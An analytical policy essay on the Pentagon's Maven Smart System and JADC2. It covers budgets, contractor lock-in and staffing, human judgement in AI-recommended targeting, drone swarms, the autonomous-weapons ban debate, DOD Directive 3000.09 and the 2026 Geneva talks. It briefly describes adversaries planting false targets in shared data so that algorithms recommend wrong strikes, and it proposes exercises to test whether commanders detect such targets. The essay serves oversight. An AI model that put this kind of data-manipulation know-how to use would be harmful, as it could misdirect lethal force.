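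The change gives Maven its own line in the defence budget and a place in DOD's five-year spending plan. Congress can see how much DOD requests for it each year and can choose to provide less. DOD had already signed a five-year contract worth $480 million with Palantir in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). They included moving control of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the CDAO. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear accountability, but DOD declined to answer questions about the transition, citing operational security.

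It is not clear that DOD met the deadline. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven team as one of his office's flagships (Stanley, 2026). Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quoted a senior official as saying that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, but neither official quoted in the article said that the transition was complete. In November DOD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), lists Maven among the "digital programs" the office supports, which doesn't settle Maven's formal status.

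Maven's use is still spreading. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps told its commands to give accounts to all authorised personnel. The Marines' official message describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to DOD.

Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has doubts about Maven's new status that resemble Groen's about JADC2. She told DefenseScoop that Maven had succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would probably not have grown so much if it had become a program of record earlier. She worries that the rules will stifle it. But she also thinks the change will push the services to take responsibility for training and maintenance, and that Congress would want more oversight.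 The timing looks about right, because DOD experimented while few people depended on Maven and is adding formal controls now that many do.

A larger risk is that DOD will be unable to replace Palantir. Officials told GAO in 2025 that they feared becoming locked into one contractor's AI software, which the CDAO was using in its experiments. GAO did not name the product, though Maven fits the description. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the main platform for command and control, DOD would be tied to Palantir for a decade. Owning the data helps only if another company's software can use it. Congress could ask DOD to prove that it can, with a trial before the contract ends in 2029.

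Feinberg also took up Hoehn's question of who should manage JADC2. Hoehn had suggested that Congress might create or choose one organisation to run the programme, its network design and its finances, and cited the F-35 fighter's joint office as a precedent. Feinberg asked for a plan that would consider a single manager for CJADC2, reporting directly to the department's leadership, and might move Maven into the same office. By August, officials had also floated an office that would build Maven into a new platform and program of record for CJADC2, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but a Pentagon official would not directly clarify the idea's status.

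A budget line for Maven will show Congress what one platform costs, but not the cost of the radios, sensors and computers it depends on. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that secure computing was "very expensive" and that DOD had asked Congress to fund it through a separate programme called AI Arsenal. The Army has its own new command network, and DefenseScoop reports that GAO has asked for a preliminary estimate of its lifetime cost and a schedule showing which units will get it each year. GAO asked much the same questions about ABMS in 2020.

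The total for AI is also hard to interpret. DOD requested $58.5 billion for AI-related investments in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The description covers AI-enabled warfare and "broader departmental innovation", which is so broad that the figure has the same problem as Govini's estimate.

### Fewer people or different ones

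Equipment is only part of what the network could cost, because the services may also need different forces to use it. Hoehn noted that the Marine Corps was already eliminating units that did not fit the national strategy, and that Project Overmatch might change the number and types of ships the Navy buys. He also asked how the services would divide capabilities between full-time forces and reserves. The Army had moved logistics units into the reserves, so it would presumably have to call them up before it could fight a large war.

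The June 2026 Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper deals mainly with people and their skills. CRS found no statement from DOD that it intends to use AI to shrink the armed forces overall. AI might let some headquarters, logistics and support organisations work with fewer people, but DOD would also need more people to manage data, defend networks and test the AI. CRS therefore thinks local adjustments are more likely than immediate or force-wide cuts.

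Together, the two papers raise a problem that neither discusses. Support work may be easier to automate than combat, and the Army keeps much of its logistics in the reserves, so some of the savings could come from units it needs only in a major war. Those units would be tempting to cut because they would look underused in peacetime. Congress would need to know whether the software could do their work in a long war, even after an enemy had broken the network.

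DOD competes with private companies for people who understand AI, and it can hire contractors to fill the gaps. CRS warns that relying too heavily on contractors could cause DOD to lose its own expertise and make operations less dependable. It could also make AI appear to save more labour than it does if Congress counts only people in uniform. CRS suggests asking DOD how it measures AI's effect on productivity and on the number of workers it needs.

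## How much should be left to human judgement?

Hoehn's main concern about AI in command is that an officer could keep the legal authority to order an attack while software does most of the deciding. This concern comes from his five questions about command. In the past, the equipment (the "how") served the commander (the "who"), so a better radio delivered an order faster but didn't change its content.

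AI can change the content of an order. Its algorithms make recommendations to commanders who, Hoehn writes, "may not understand the information or the process that produced the recommendation". A commander who approves one without that understanding has formally made the decision, but the algorithms did much of the reasoning. This is why Hoehn writes that "who" and "how" begin to look similar.

The other three questions change too. Scattered units are harder for an enemy to find, but their commander may need software to keep control of them. Jamming and cyber attacks may require a response faster than any person can choose one, in which case people can only set rules in advance and review the results.

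Suppose a commander is hunting for mobile missile launchers in an area that contains 10 of them and 2,000 lorries. The software correctly flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lorries. That makes nine or ten launchers and about 20 lorries, so roughly two out of three alerts will be wrong, even though the software is rarely wrong about any one vehicle. One alert reaches the commander with advice to fire a long-range missile within five minutes, before the vehicle moves. The commander can look at the image and perhaps a confidence score, but the chance of hitting a lorry also depends on how many lorries are in the area, which the screen may not show. Sending a drone for a closer look would help, but a real launcher might escape in the meantime.

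Leaving decisions to human judgement therefore sacrifices some of the speed that DOD wants from JADC2. Hoehn reports that the US military intends to keep humans involved throughout the process. This is a low standard, because even a commander who presses a button after five seconds would meet it.

### Two short paragraphs for Congress

Hoehn covers human judgement in two short paragraphs, largely made up of questions for Congress. He asks how large a part AI should play in decisions and what level of human judgement lethal weapons require. He doesn't propose a test for DOD to apply or a threshold, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for review, probably because he regarded AI as Sayler's subject. CRS's neutrality doesn't fully explain the omission, since he sets out options for connecting radios in the same report.

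Hoehn writes that DOD had concentrated on how to structure its data but had not explained how it would keep the data in JADC2 accurate and secure. Errors in the data could lead an algorithm to recommend targets that waste expensive munitions. An enemy might also manipulate the data in the cloud, and he asks whether DOD's security plans are good enough to prevent this.

The two issues are more closely connected than Hoehn presents them. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person can notice that something is wrong. If an enemy has put false aircraft into the shared data, the algorithm's recommendation will look sensible to a commander who relies on the same data. The commander needs at least one source of information outside the shared data.

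Congress could ask DOD to test in exercises whether commanders catch false targets. The organisers would plant false targets in the data and count how many the commanders approved, with and without time pressure. If commanders approved nearly all of them, their approval would be a weak safeguard. DOD could then set a minimum detection rate for units to meet before using the software for lethal strikes. Hoehn's passage includes no threshold of this kind.

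People also make terrible mistakes without AI. Michael DeVine's appendix to the 2022 uncrewed aircraft report describes the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed at least 10 Afghans, seven of them children. Analysts had wrongly identified an imminent terrorist threat. Kenneth McKenzie, the general in charge of the region, said his forces "did not have the luxury of developing pattern of life", meaning they had not watched the target's routine for long enough. The United States reportedly lost 90 percent of its capacity to collect intelligence in Afghanistan by drone when it withdrew from the country. Keeping people in charge of the strike did not help much, because they knew too little.

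### Wingmen, dogfights and swarms

In the report that Hoehn coordinated, Sayler's pages on AI-enabled aircraft begin with teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The Army's Apache helicopter pilots could already steer certain drones and control their sensors. The Air Force wanted a "loyal wingman" that would accompany a crewed aircraft but fly itself. Its Skyborg programme was developing drones for tasks such as identifying targets and electronic warfare. The Air Force had also tested a stealthy drone called Valkyrie as a relay between F-22 and F-35 fighters, which cannot exchange data directly in stealth mode. Valkyrie can reportedly carry up to four small bombs.

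DARPA went further with its Air Combat Evolution programme, in which AI flies the aircraft in a dogfight. In trials in August 2020, the best algorithm beat an Air Force pilot in all five simulated fights, partly with manoeuvres that a human pilot would have considered too risky. This was good evidence that AI could handle a simulated F-16, but no real aircraft was at risk. DARPA planned to move from commercial drones to combat aircraft in fiscal years 2023 and 2024.

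DARPA's intended division of labour is more relevant to Hoehn's question than the score. The pilot would choose the strategy, targets and weapons, and AI would handle the flying. But in JADC2, the algorithm identifies targets and recommends the weapon. DOD was reserving these decisions for a person in the cockpit while building software to do much of the same work at headquarters. The difference is defensible if staff at headquarters have more time to check the software's recommendations, but it makes less sense if the software is meant to save that time.

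In his part of the report by Hoehn and colleagues, Hoehn discusses trust. Analysts disagree about whether drones should attack enemies close to friendly troops. Some say that soldiers are more comfortable with a pilot overhead who can see where they are. Others reply that most soldiers have had little experience with drones, and that special operations forces, who directed many such strikes in Iraq and Syria, may be happier to call on them. The second explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring, because people can get used to a system without learning when it fails. A commander who has approved a hundred good recommendations may check the next one less carefully.

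Swarms make it hardest for a person to approve each target. The drones in a swarm coordinate among themselves to carry out a mission, so one person can operate many of them. The Navy had launched 33 small Coyote drones in 40 seconds, and DARPA was working on swarms of up to 250 air and ground vehicles. If an operator spent ten seconds approving a target for each of 250 vehicles, the last would wait more than 40 minutes, so the operator can realistically approve only the swarm's task.

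Drone swarms are also cheap. Sayler says a Coyote costs about $15,000 without a warhead, so 100 of them would cost half as much as one $3 million Patriot interceptor. An enemy defending against them may run out of money or missiles first. The military therefore has a strong reason to use swarms, but it loses much of the saving in personnel if a person has to approve every target.

### The arguments over a ban

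In her passages on LAWS, Sayler distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target or a specific group of targets. A human-supervised weapon can select its own targets, but the operator can watch and stop it. LAWS need no operator once activated, and they appeal to militaries mainly because they could keep operating when jamming has cut the communications link.

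About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by 2022. They feared that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons did. They also doubted that LAWS could comply with the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Some supporters of a ban appealed to the "principles of humanity" in the Martens Clause, part of the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention. Critics answered that the clause had never been used to ban a weapon and that the clause's legal status was questionable.

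The practical case for restrictions is harder to dismiss. Any automated system can go wrong because of hacking, software errors or enemy deception. With LAWS, the operator would probably be unable to stop a mistaken attack, so one fault could kill many civilians or friendly troops. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn argues that swarms of LAWS could be weapons of mass destruction. Someone could also pair LAWS with biometric databases to target particular people or ethnic groups.

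The US government opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that they might hit military targets more accurately and harm fewer civilians, and that the people who deployed them would remain accountable. The accuracy argument is plausible but incomplete, because precision doesn't help if the weapon has selected the wrong target. Rules can easily make the operator accountable, but this is much less fair if the operator could not have predicted what the weapon would do. Other opponents worried that a ban would discourage research useful to civilians, such as robots that care for the elderly. This is their weakest argument, because a treaty can prohibit a weapon without prohibiting the cameras and software it shares with a care robot.

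Sayler gives Congress more options than Hoehn does. Members could hold hearings or require DOD to report on its decisions to develop or field LAWS, its efforts to reduce the risks, and what adversaries are building. They could also ask whether DOD has collected its training data ethically and tested it for bias. If a president negotiated a treaty, the Senate would have to give its advice and consent.

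It is probably too late for a ban to be pre-emptive. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The claim that the drone is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but onboard AI could adjust a drone's course after it lost its radio link.

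A 2021 United Nations report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya. Sayler thought the Kargu-2 probably did not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because the same report described it as "programmed to attack targets". The drone's manufacturer also disputes that it was fully autonomous.

### What the Pentagon requires

DOD's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the January 2023 version was the first major update since then. As Lawfare explains, the directive only specifies when a highly autonomous weapon needs an extra review before development, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it bans certain weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the extra review "in cases of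 urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023), which would presumably include a war with China.

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile over open water, while a drone over a city may be able to wait. But DOD could set different standards for different situations, and a phrase that covers all of them gives Congress little to enforce.

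Many of the limits are choices that DOD or a manufacturer could reverse. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can find and track targets themselves and could arguably count as autonomous weapons. In 2023 its chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether each drone attacked. DOD does not appear to authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but Just Security found no direct statement that the department isn't using them.

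Approval can also come too early. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a formation of tanks 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spots it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The commander approved an attack on "a particular formation", which the directive allows as a target for a semi-autonomous weapon. But the drones now have to determine which tanks belonged to that formation. If they hit the wrong vehicles, it isn't clear whether the commander is responsible.

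Approval at the moment of a strike may come too late, because software may already have chosen which of several thousand vehicles to show the commander, how to describe them and which weapon to suggest. The commander can reject a bad target but may never see a better one that the software left out. AI has already automated or informed steps before and after the firing of weapons in the war in Iran, according to Just Security. The article doesn't report how often officers rejected the software's advice, so it isn't evidence that their approval was a formality.

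The directive is poorly suited to this problem because it classifies weapons. If AI compiles a target list and an officer approves each strike, an ordinary missile used in those strikes is not autonomous, however little the officer checked. The company Scale AI wants to go further with "agentic warfare", in which software plans and carries out actions in several steps. It is unclear where that would fit in DOD's categories. People would also need to exercise judgement before the operation, by deciding what evidence is needed to identify a target and testing whether the software applies that standard.

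A proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) would replace "meaningful" human control, the usual phrase in international debates, with "mindful" control, meaning deliberate and conscious judgement. The new word is better because it would exclude a reflexive click. But DOD would still need a way to measure mindful control, such as the planted targets suggested above.

President Trump ordered DOD to update its policy in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, with a deadline of 90 days according to Just Security. The memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their products. That requirement followed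 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over issues including the use of Anthropic's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. Holding commanders accountable is the obvious choice, but it is hard to do fairly if they can't understand the recommendations they approve.

In October, GAO reported that, according to officials, some of DOD's AI projects did not closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and ways to see through camouflage, where a mistake could put the wrong object on a commander's screen. DOD is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of October 2027 for the command to be operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term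 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). That gives Congress less than a year to ask what level of human judgement the new command will require.

### The Geneva decision

Countries have discussed LAWS for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. On 21 November, the parties agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not decide whether the accord would be legally binding.

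The agreement was weaker than most countries wanted. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Sayler's report gives a much lower figure of about 30, but that is for countries that want a complete ban, and a country can support binding rules without wanting one.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of another two years' delay. The campaigners are probably right about the pace, but an agreement that left out the main producers of these weapons would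 do little to restrain them.

Even a binding treaty might not cover JADC2. If the treaty dealt only with weapons that select and attack targets on their own, an army could comply by having an officer approve each recommendation.
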